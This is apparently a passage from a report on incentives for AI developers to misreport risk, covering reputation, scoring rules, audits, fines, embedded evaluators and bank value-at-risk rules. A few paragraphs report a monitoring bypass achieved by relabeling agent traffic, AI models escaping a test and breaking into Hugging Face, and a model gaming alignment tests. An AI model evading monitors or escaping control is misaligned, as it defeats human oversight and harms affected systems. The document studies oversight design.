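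When the overseer doesn't know a developer's cost, Pei's formula gives a developer with a cost of 0.2 up to about 0.50. The developer gains because the overseer thinks it might be one of the more scrupulous ones. It does this by lying some of the time, which damages its reputation, and then rebuilding that reputation with honest reports. More scrupulous developers also lie occasionally, so a single lie doesn't prove that a developer is less scrupulous.

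These figures are the most that a very patient developer could earn, and it would earn less in other equilibria. They are still a reason for overseers not to restore full trust each time a developer files a few good reports, because doing so may let it profit from another lie.

### When a well-meaning developer plays down a warning

Reputation can also make an honest developer misreport. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser has the same aims as the decision-maker but still has a reason to lie. The opening example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. Saying so would make a policymaker more likely to think her racist and to discount her later advice, including advice on other subjects. If she cares enough about those later decisions, she recommends affirmative action anyway.

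A developer that has found a real danger is in the same position if the overseer suspects, like critics who call AI warnings marketing, that some developers exaggerate. In a simple example, half of all developers are sincere and want the overseer to have the right estimate, while the other half always warn. Half of all models are dangerous, and a developer's tests are right about whether a model is dangerous three times out of four. The overseer learns whether the model was dangerous after acting.

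A sincere developer whose tests show danger puts the chance of danger at 75%. Its warning raises the overseer's estimate from 50% to only 58%, because many developers would have warned whatever their tests showed. An all-clear lowers the estimate to 25%, because only sincere developers give one. The table applies Morris's formulas to what happens next.

| Report and outcome | Overseer's estimate now | Chance the developer is sincere, afterwards | Overseer's estimate after its next warning |
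|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, danger was real | 58% | 43% | 57% |
| Warning, false alarm | 58% | 20% | 53% |
| All-clear, either outcome | 25% | 100% | 75% |

Even a correct warning lowers the regulator's estimate of the probability that the developer is sincere, from 50% to 43%, because a sincere developer misses danger one time in four, while a developer that always warns never misses it.

If harm is proportional to the square of the error, an alarmed developer that warns instead of giving the all-clear reduces the expected harm from this decision by 0.222. It also increases the expected harm from the next decision by about 0.019, because the overseer will take its next warning less seriously. The developer therefore warns unless the next decision matters at least about 12 times as much as this one. So even a developer that wants the overseer to get the right answer may deflate a worrying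 result from a minor model, reporting a low risk to save its credibility for a far more important model later.

When sincere developers withhold more of their warnings, the remaining ones look even more like exaggeration, so a warning achieves less and developers lose less by withholding it. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, reports about the first one convey nothing. However, reputation is sure to destroy the information only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

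The direction of the distortion depends on what the overseer suspects. Most overseers probably worry more about developers that always give the all-clear. The distortion then reverses, and a sincere developer with good results has a reason to report more risk than it believes. If the overseer suspects both kinds of bias equally, sincere developers can tell the truth as long as there are only two possible reports. On a finer scale, Morris expects reports to cluster in the middle. Even this isn't certain, since Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the suspect position to protect their reputation.

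This complicates the case for discounts based on track records. Keeping a record restrains biased developers and helps the overseer recognise them, but it may also silence sincere ones. Morris finds that any of these effects can dominate. An overseer that can bind itself could reduce the silencing of sincere developers by promising that an accurate warning would never lower a developer's standing, even though such a warning is weak evidence of bias in this example.

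Truthful reporting can also survive if developers like telling the truth, or if they can prove afterwards what their tests showed. To have that proof, a developer could deposit its raw results with a third party when it writes the report. This would protect it against a charge of exaggerating, at least where the alarm came from test results and not from its staff's general impressions.

### Keeping score when disasters are rare

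Building a track record requires comparing reports with outcomes, and weather forecasters have plenty of outcomes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a rule in 1950 that penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Honest forecasts earn the lowest penalty on average. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 40% but says 10% adds 0.09 to the expected penalty.

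The incentive to report honestly almost disappears when disasters are rare. A developer that believes the chance of a disaster this year is 1 in 100 but reports 1 in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001 to its expected penalty. If its belief is right, the false report scores better than an honest one in the 99 years out of 100 without a disaster. A logarithmic scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, but the false report still scores better until a disaster happens.

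The overseer also learns very little from uneventful years. Suppose every developer reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 per release. The report is accurate for half of them, but the other half know that their risk is 1 in 100. After a developer has made 20 releases without a disaster, the chance that it is truthful has risen only from 50% to 55%. Reaching 95% would take about 300 such releases.

A wrong forecast doesn't prove dishonesty, because an honest developer can be mistaken about its own model. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to insiders whose private information is unreliable. Opportunistic insiders can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming fully certain that they are dishonest, because each misleading announcement might have been an honest error. Developers' judgements about catastrophic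 risk are probably even less reliable than insiders' views of share prices, and the outcomes that would test them are far rarer.

An overseer can get around some of this by scoring forecasts of things that happen often. It could ask a developer to predict how well its next model will do on a particular test, how long outside testers will need to get past a safeguard, or how many serious incidents there will be in the next six months. The overseer would then check whether the errors lean one way. An even-handed forecaster would have only about a 2% chance of being too reassuring in 15 or more of 20 forecasts.

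Such scores help identify developers that are sincerely overoptimistic, since a company that repeatedly underestimates its models' abilities is probably underestimating the more serious risks too. They are less useful against a developer that misreports on purpose. It knows which forecasts the overseer can score, so it can be accurate about those and understate the risk of a catastrophe, much as the opportunists in the five-round example were honest until the end.

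A receiver can discipline a sender without observing any outcomes. Pei mentions work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos on repeated reports whose truth the receiver never learns. They show that such a relationship is equivalent to a single report in which the sender can back up its claim by destroying a limited amount of its own money. In the repeated game, the sender gives up goodwill instead of money. An overseer could become more sceptical each time a developer reported a low risk, and less sceptical each time it reported a high one. The developer would then have a reason to reserve low-risk reports for the models it thought were safe. But the overseer would need some idea of how many low-risk reports to expect, and if most of a developer's models were safe, this rule would penalise it for saying so.

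## Audits and penalties

An overseer can check a report without waiting for later events, by reading the developer's logs, repeating its tests and questioning its staff. It can then fine the developer for anything it misreported. Checking is expensive, so the overseer has to decide how often to do it and whose reports to check.

### How much checking makes honesty pay

Suppose a developer with a dangerous model gains g by reporting a low risk, perhaps because it can then launch without extra safeguards. If the overseer catches the false report, the developer loses this gain and pays a fine of F. When the chance of detection is p, a false report is worth

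(1 − p) × g − p × F

on average. An honest report is worth zero here, so honesty pays if

p ≥ g/(g + F).

If a developer gains g = 100 from a false report that isn't caught, and the fine is 400, the overseer has to catch 20% of false reports to deter them. With a fine of 1, it has to catch 99%. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that governments can therefore check rarely and fine heavily, since raising a fine costs much less than hiring another inspector.

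F covers everything the developer loses on top of g. If an exposed false report also drives away customers worth 200, a fine of 1 brings F to 201, and a detection rate of 33% is enough.

The formula also assumes that the overseer can take back the whole gain, but a developer may keep some of it, such as the customers it won before anyone noticed. If it keeps half, a fine of 400 requires a detection rate of 22% instead of 20% to deter false reports. A fine of 1 no longer deters them, even if the overseer catches every one.

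Heavy fines can discourage accurate reporting when auditors make mistakes. If a safe developer that reports a low risk has a 5% chance of being wrongly fined 400, it loses 20 on average by doing so. To avoid this, it may overstate its risk or say as little as it can.

### Whether an audit would find the error

The chance of detection is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the error. If an audit finds the error half the time, the overseer has to audit 40% of developers to catch 20% of false reports. If it finds the error only 15% of the time, auditing everyone isn't enough, and the fine would have to rise from 400 to about 567.

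For AI, the chance that an audit catches a false report depends heavily on what the report claims. An auditor with the right logs can establish whether a filter was running. A claim that a model wouldn't turn against its developer is much harder to check. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would do so, and that good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them.

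What an audit can find also depends on the auditor's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. An outsider could hardly have found this flaw by sending the model questions.

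In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

The threat of a fine can't make a developer report a fault it doesn't know about, and even the developer's own tests can miss a serious one. Charnock and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", an Anthropic model that sought rewards so strongly that it readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in it.

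Employees can raise the chance of detection even without an audit. If audits catch 10% of false reports and employees independently expose 10%, then 19% are detected overall.

### Which reports to audit

The economist Robert Townsend studied this problem in 1979 under the name costly state verification. In his model, an investor funds a business, and only the owner can see its profits unless the investor pays to inspect the books. Townsend found that the investor should set a fixed repayment and inspect only when the owner claims to have earned too little to pay it. Loans work roughly like this, with bankruptcy as the inspection. The investor has no reason to inspect an owner who pays in full, since no owner gains by falsely claiming to be able to pay.

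A developer usually saves money by claiming that the risk is low. Suppose 70% of reports make that claim and the overseer can afford to audit 14% of all reports. If it chooses reports at random, it audits 14% of the low-risk ones, which is too few to deter a developer with g = 100 and F = 400. If it audits only low-risk reports, it can check 20% of them, just enough to deter that developer.

The overseer can audit less often by considering what each developer stands to gain from misreporting. With the same fine, deterring a developer that would gain 300 takes a 43% chance of detection, while deterring one that would gain 25 takes only 6%. The overseer may still want to check an occasional report of high risk, since some developers overstate their risk.

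Townsend also showed that checking at random can be cheaper than checking every suspicious claim. But the investor must then commit to keep checking owners it expects to be telling the truth.

### Why some misreporting persists

Suppose an audit costs the overseer 2 and always exposes a false report, which prevents a loss of 100. If the overseer believed every low-risk report, it would stop auditing to save money. Every developer with a dangerous model would then report a low risk, and the overseer would have to start auditing again. Game theorists call this an inspection game and began studying it in the 1960s to work out how to verify arms-control treaties.

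In equilibrium, the overseer audits 20% of low-risk reports, which makes a dangerous developer indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Some developers must then lie, or the overseer would have no reason to audit. If m is the share of low-risk reports that are false, an audit prevents an average loss of 100m and costs 2. The overseer is indifferent when these are equal, so m is 2%. In general,

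share of low-risk reports that are false = cost of an audit / loss that a successful audit prevents.

If a fifth of all models are dangerous, about 8% of their developers lie. If audits miss some false reports, the share must be divided by the chance that an audit catches one.

| Fine | Cost of an audit | False reports that an audit finds | Low-risk reports audited | Low-risk reports that are false |
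|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | All | 20% | 2% |
| 900 | 2 | All | 10% | 2% |
| 400 | 1 | All | 20% | 1% |
| 400 | 2 | Half | 40% | 4% |

Raising the fine doesn't reduce the share of false reports, because the overseer responds by auditing less. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the same argument about police and criminals in 1990. To reduce misreporting, the overseer needs cheaper audits or better ones. (If the fine is too small for any amount of auditing to deter developers, raising it does help. With a fine of 1 and audits that find only half of all false reports, every dangerous developer lies, even if the overseer audits them all.)

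Commitment helps the overseer far more with audits than with choosing how much weight to give a report, where it cut the error by only 9%. An overseer that could bind itself to audit just over 20% of low-risk reports would deter all the lies, at a cost of about 0.4 per report. Without commitment, it spends the same 0.4 on audits and loses another 1.6 to the lies it misses. A law that fixes the number of audits could therefore prevent most of a regulator's losses. But the audits would hardly ever find anything, so the regulator might struggle to justify its budget.

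Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, find a related problem in paying private auditors. In their model, auditors first decide whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies see this before deciding how safely to behave. If the government pays auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies, an auditor with good methods earns little, because companies behave safely once they see those methods, so auditors don't invest. Bova et al. recommend paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. The government then has to watch the industry closely enough to find such evidence itself.

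### Audits in place of a discount

Audits reduce the need for a discount. Suppose a fifth of models are dangerous, with a true risk of 11, and the rest are safe, with a true risk of 1. Without audits, if every developer reports 1, the overseer has to add 2 to each report to be right on average. If audits bring the share of false reports down to 2%, the overseer only has to add 0.2.

In the earlier models, where developers choose how much to understate a figure instead of choosing between two reports, audits raise the misreporting cost, c. If the fine grows with the square of the understatement, doubling the chance of detection doubles the expected fine for any given understatement. If fines are the only misreporting cost, this halves both the understatement and the correction the overseer eventually learns to make.

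A discount can also reduce the need for audits. Suppose the overseer requires moderate safeguards even from developers that report a low risk, which halves what a dangerous developer gains by lying. The overseer then needs to audit only 11% of low-risk reports instead of 20%. But the safeguards also make each lie less harmful. If they halve the loss that an audit prevents, the overseer has less reason to audit, and the share of false reports doubles from 2% to 4%.

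These effects cancel out for the overseer, whose total loss is still 2 per low-risk report. Honest developers are worse off because they must pay for safeguards their models don't need. So an overseer that can't commit to an audit rate gains nothing from this discount, although one that can't afford any audits may have no better option.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The auditors discussed so far work for the overseer, but in many industries the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many factories have to submit a yearly pollution audit to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there.

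The experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the existing system, in which each factory hired its own auditor and negotiated the fee. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the readings at some of these factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

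Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, much like the reports of a developer that only cares about passing a threshold.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones. This suggests that the regulator would have acted against factories earlier if the reports had been accurate. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

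The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the readings.

The same economists also tested whether more inspections would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that when the regulator doubled its inspections of some factories in Gujarat, choosing the extra visits at random, compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors using their own judgement went mostly to the factories they expected to be dirtiest, and the economists estimate that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as random ones would have. An AI overseer should probably choose carefully which developers to audit before it pays for more audits.

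### What the law penalises

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026, bans developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most powerful models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The ban also covers statements about how developers manage that risk and whether they follow their own safety frameworks, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.

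Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, depending on its severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the amendments that lowered it also exempted statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects developers that make honest mistakes, but dishonest developers can also try to use it as a defence.

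New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, lets the state's Attorney General sue large developers for false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine a company that provides a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, if the company intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. It can also fine a company that refuses to let it evaluate a model. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

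The table shows how likely detection would have to be to deter a false report worth $100 million to the developer if the maximum fine were the only penalty.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 99% |
| SB 53 before the amendments | $10 million | 91% |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 97% |
| EU AI Act, for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion | $600 million | 14% |

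On these figures, the American fines add almost nothing to the loss of the gain from a false statement. They may still matter if a state can count each false document as a separate violation, if a finding of dishonesty would drive away customers and investors, or if the false statement was worth much less than $100 million.

A ban on false statements can also encourage silence. In the comments on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, readers argued over whether the penalty for false statements would make developers even less willing to discuss catastrophic risk. One reader thought the penalty was worthwhile as long as developers are required to make sufficiently detailed statements. SB 53 requires such detail to some extent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic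 risk assessments and disclose any involvement by outside evaluators. They must also send a state agency an assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

The public doesn't see the assessments of internal use or the confidential summaries that the state receives. Outsiders therefore can't compare the summaries with what they know, so detecting misreporting depends mainly on the agency and whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but the amendments removed that protection for contractors.

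The law doesn't require audits. According to another California State Assembly analysis, a draft would have required them from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Charnock and colleagues describe that audit as covering compliance with SB 315's requirements, so an auditor may not have to decide whether a developer's stated view of its own risk is sincere.

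Neither California nor the European Commission seems to have fined anyone for a misleading risk report. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the suit concerns inadequate safeguards.

The US Federal Trade Commission is using its older power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had sought documents on incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order and can then fine the company for breaking it, so F is close to zero the first time, apart from legal costs and bad publicity.

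### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside checks on AI developers are voluntary, and the developer and the evaluator negotiate the terms. The most thorough are embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company and, ideally, can see what its own risk assessors see. American banks and nuclear plants have long had resident inspectors, but those inspectors work for the government.

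Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

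METR previously had weaker rights. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, the company could have blocked the whole review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the evaluators made only minor changes in response to its comments. For the November review of automated research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

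Readers can assume the worst about a redaction they know about, but if no review is published, they can't tell whether the developer has blocked a bad one. Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise in which the developer can block the findings but the evaluator still announces that the review took place, so readers would hold the missing findings against the developer.

In November, OpenAI announced its first assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four groups for them: METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

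Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff have six weeks to examine a handful of models and selected records of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI has to approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

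The restriction on internal models is serious because SB 53 also keeps developers' assessments of internal use confidential. The public could therefore learn very little about a dangerous model that OpenAI never released.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo has already used that right. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment, perhaps so much that Apollo won't be able to reach a definite conclusion. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilots and approves of OpenAI's choice of evaluators, but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam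 Altman promised. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

The timing of audits also matters. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be readier to commission one-off assessments when they expect good results, and that a predictable schedule gives them time to prepare. Food and drug inspectors address the second problem by arriving unannounced. Unannounced visits would be harder at an AI company, which might first need to vet the inspectors and find them equipment. Charnock and colleagues would prefer evaluators to be present all the time and to publish detailed reports at least every three months.

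### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing and equipment costs.

Accenture, a consulting firm, also has evaluators at Anthropic, but under a very different arrangement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic, but it has an obvious interest in staying on good terms with the company. Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government funds, and that it was paying directly because neither existed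 yet.

Unpaid evaluators may still have ties to developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

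While access is voluntary, an evaluator that expects to need the developer's permission again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody pays it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them disclose conflicts of interest and having them wait before taking a job at a developer they have assessed. They also oppose any payment that depends on the result. These rules would help, but the developer would still choose its evaluator.

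Several legislative proposals would make the relationship between developers and auditors more formal. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors that report to federal overseers. A similar California bill failed, while Connecticut has passed a law that sets up a trial with up to five such organisations. Under these schemes, developers usually still select and pay the auditor, as companies do with credit rating agencies, so an auditor known for being strict could lose clients, as an honest pollution auditor might have in Gujarat.

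Gujarat's solution would be to charge every developer a fee, pool the money and let the government assign auditors at random. But AI has only a few competent evaluators, and random assignment needs a reasonable number. A second team would also have to repeat part of the first team's work, and it is easier to repeat a smokestack measurement than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. The second team could still repeat some of the work, such as rerunning a test or checking that a monitoring system covers the traffic it should.

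AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that accepted a developer's overly optimistic account would set its premium too low and lose money when something went wrong, so the developer would gain little by looking for a lenient insurer. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses. For a catastrophe, an insurer would have few past claims on which to base a premium, and it could lose no more than its own capital, however large the damage.

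## Banks that report their own risk to regulators

Since the late 1990s, large banks have estimated how much their traders could lose, and regulators have multiplied the estimate by at least three to decide how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and banks tend to regard it as expensive, so they have a reason to report a low figure. But unlike an AI developer's risk report, the estimate can be checked every trading day against what the bank gained or lost.

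### Value-at-risk and the multiplier

The estimate is called value-at-risk. At the 99% level that regulators chose, it is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. One common method is to calculate what the bank's current holdings would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days. If they would have lost more than $100 million on exactly five of those days, the one-day value-at-risk is about $100 million.

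Regulators want enough capital to cover ten days of losses. Banks usually multiply the one-day figure by √10, which gives about $316 million here. With a multiplier of 3, the bank needs about $949 million of capital.

Banks have a lot of discretion over their risk estimates. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) points out that these estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how much prices vary and how closely they move together. A bank that bases those assumptions on a calm period will report less risk.

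The multiplier wasn't meant only as a discount for biased estimates. According to GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital*, it also provides a cushion against rare events, such as market breaks, without making banks model them. Commenters on the draft rule thought it was too high, the Basel Committee reported. (The committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors to set international standards.)

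### Counting the bad days

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) raises the multiplier for banks whose estimates prove too low. Every quarter, the supervisor counts exceptions, which are the days out of the last 250 on which the bank lost more than its value-at-risk. An accurate estimate should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance of this result if the estimate is accurate |
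|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.2% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 2.7% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.3% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | Under 0.1% |

A bank with five to nine exceptions faces the surcharge unless it can show that its model is sound. With ten or more, the surcharge is almost automatic. In serious cases, the supervisor can also stop the bank from using its own model.

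Even with 250 results a year, the test often misses banks that underestimate their risk. If a bank's losses exceed its estimate twice as often as they should, it still has a 44% chance of having no more than four exceptions.

The committee set the surcharge mainly to correct low estimates. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's estimate covers only 98% of days. If daily results follow a bell curve, the estimate would have to be about 14% higher to cover 99%, and raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly makes up the difference.

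### What the rule rewards

The multiplier corresponds to a weight of b = 3 in the earlier model, so each dollar a bank takes off its ten-day estimate lowers its capital requirement by three dollars. The surcharge counters this incentive by acting as a misreporting cost.

The table combines the two for a bank whose true ten-day value-at-risk is $100 million. It assumes that daily results follow a bell curve and that the bank always misreports by the same proportion.

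| Reported value-at-risk | Exceptions expected per year | Average multiplier | Average capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | 0.7 | 3.00 | $360 million |
| $100 million (accurate) | 2.5 | 3.05 | $305 million |
| $80 million | 7.8 | 3.67 | $293 million |
| $50 million | 31 | 4.00 | $200 million |

A bank that reports $80 million needs slightly less capital than an honest one, even once the surcharge applies. It saves more at first because it needs only $240 million until the fifth exception, which takes about eight months at that rate.

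So the surcharge alone doesn't give a bank enough reason to report honestly. A bank that reported $50 million would hold about a third less capital, although with 31 exceptions a year it would probably lose the right to use its own model. Most of the deterrence has to come from that threat, along with extra scrutiny and embarrassment. These should be least effective against a bank that is desperate for capital now and worries less about next year.

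Overstating risk is expensive. A bank that reports $120 million needs $55 million more capital than an honest one and avoids only a surcharge that averages $5 million.

### Banks that overstated their risk

Early evidence showed banks overstating their risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied daily results from six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses should have exceeded the banks' value-at-risk estimates on about 36 of 3,640 bank-days, but did so on only 16. At four of the banks, the average value-at-risk was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss it was supposed to predict.

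*Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found even more caution at Canada's six largest banks, which overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. In 7,354 trading days, a bank's losses exceeded its Value-at-Risk only twice, compared with an expected 74 times.

The high estimates weren't especially informative. Losses at the American banks exceeded the banks' estimates 16 times, sometimes by a wide margin, and 14 of those times were between August and October 1998, around the time of Russia's default. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' estimates with a simple statistical forecast based only on each bank's past daily profits and losses. The forecast was lower on average at five of the six banks, and losses exceeded it on about 1% of days, the intended rate. When markets became turbulent, the forecast rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks whose losses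 had exceeded their own estimates. The banks' own estimates changed by between −20% and +30%.

In the earlier models' terms, these banks were inflating their reports, but a regulator couldn't have recovered the true risk by subtracting a fixed amount, because the reports were too high in calm markets and often too low in turbulent ones.

### Why they were so cautious

The surcharge may be one reason for the high estimates. In comments on Berkowitz and O'Brien's paper, Manganelli (2001) listed the supervisor's one-sided penalties as a cause. But the surcharge costs an honest bank so little that a bank seems unlikely to overstate its risk by 20% or more just to avoid it. The extra scrutiny after a fifth exception seems a better explanation. Begley and colleagues suggest that this scrutiny, together with the sudden rise in the multiplier, may help explain the banks' caution.

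Much of the overstatement may have been unintentional. Some banks estimated risk separately for different parts of their business and added up the results, which ignores the chance that a gain in one part will offset a loss in another. Suppose two trading desks have unrelated results that follow a bell curve, and each has a value-at-risk of $60 million. Their combined value-at-risk should be about $85 million, but adding the two figures gives $120 million, which is 41% too high. Regulators required banks to add separate estimates for the major types of risk, and several of the most cautious banks in Berkowitz and O'Brien's sample relied heavily on adding estimates.

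Fees also make estimates look more cautious than they are. Banks included fees in their daily profits but left them out of value-at-risk. At the six American banks, the average daily profit was about 0.6 standard deviations above zero. If results followed a bell curve and a bank's model assumed an average profit of zero, an otherwise accurate estimate would produce exceptions on only about 0.2% of days.

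Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees and intraday trading, and that this could let a faulty model pass and reduce the capital a bank needed. This makes a low count of exceptions harder to interpret, because a bank that seems to be overstating its risk may just be using an easier test.

Reputation could matter too, since the Canadian banks published their daily results in their annual reports, where anyone could see an exception. But the American banks overstated their risk even though their daily figures were confidential. A bank that worries about its reputation may also want to report a low figure to reassure investors.

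Crude addition and fees probably explain a good part of the caution, since neither requires a bank to give up capital on purpose. But the two studies don't measure how much each cause contributed.

### Banks that were short of capital

Begley and colleagues looked at whether banks' estimates became less cautious when capital was scarce. Their main sample covers 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations. Accurate estimates would produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) also found very cautious estimates before the crisis and too many exceptions during it.

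Because the crisis could have taken every bank by surprise, Begley and colleagues controlled for conditions that affected all the banks in a given quarter, as well as for each bank's usual number of exceptions. A bank whose ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, when the overall average was 0.54. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that a bank with that much less equity understated its risk by about 20%.

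Any extra risk-taking by struggling banks wouldn't explain the result, because their value-at-risk should rise with the risks they take and exceptions should stay at one day in 100. The link was stronger at banks with larger trading operations, which save more by understating their risk, and after a bank's share price had fallen, when raising new capital is harder. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in equity was associated with more than four extra exceptions.

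The main rival explanation is that banks' models got worse at the same time as they ran short of capital. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the jump in the multiplier at the fifth exception, which adds 0.40, while each of the next five adds only 0.10 to 0.15. A bank with few exceptions over the past three quarters has a strong reason to be careful, while one that already has four or more will probably face the surcharge anyway. The first group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for banks with four to eight.

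That comparison is limited because the second group has only 24 observations, and a bank with many recent exceptions may just have a bad model. The gap was almost as large among only banks with two to seven recent exceptions, which slightly strengthens the evidence. The link with scarce capital is more convincing because it fits several predictions about when banks would benefit from understating risk.

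### Loans, where mistakes take longer to show

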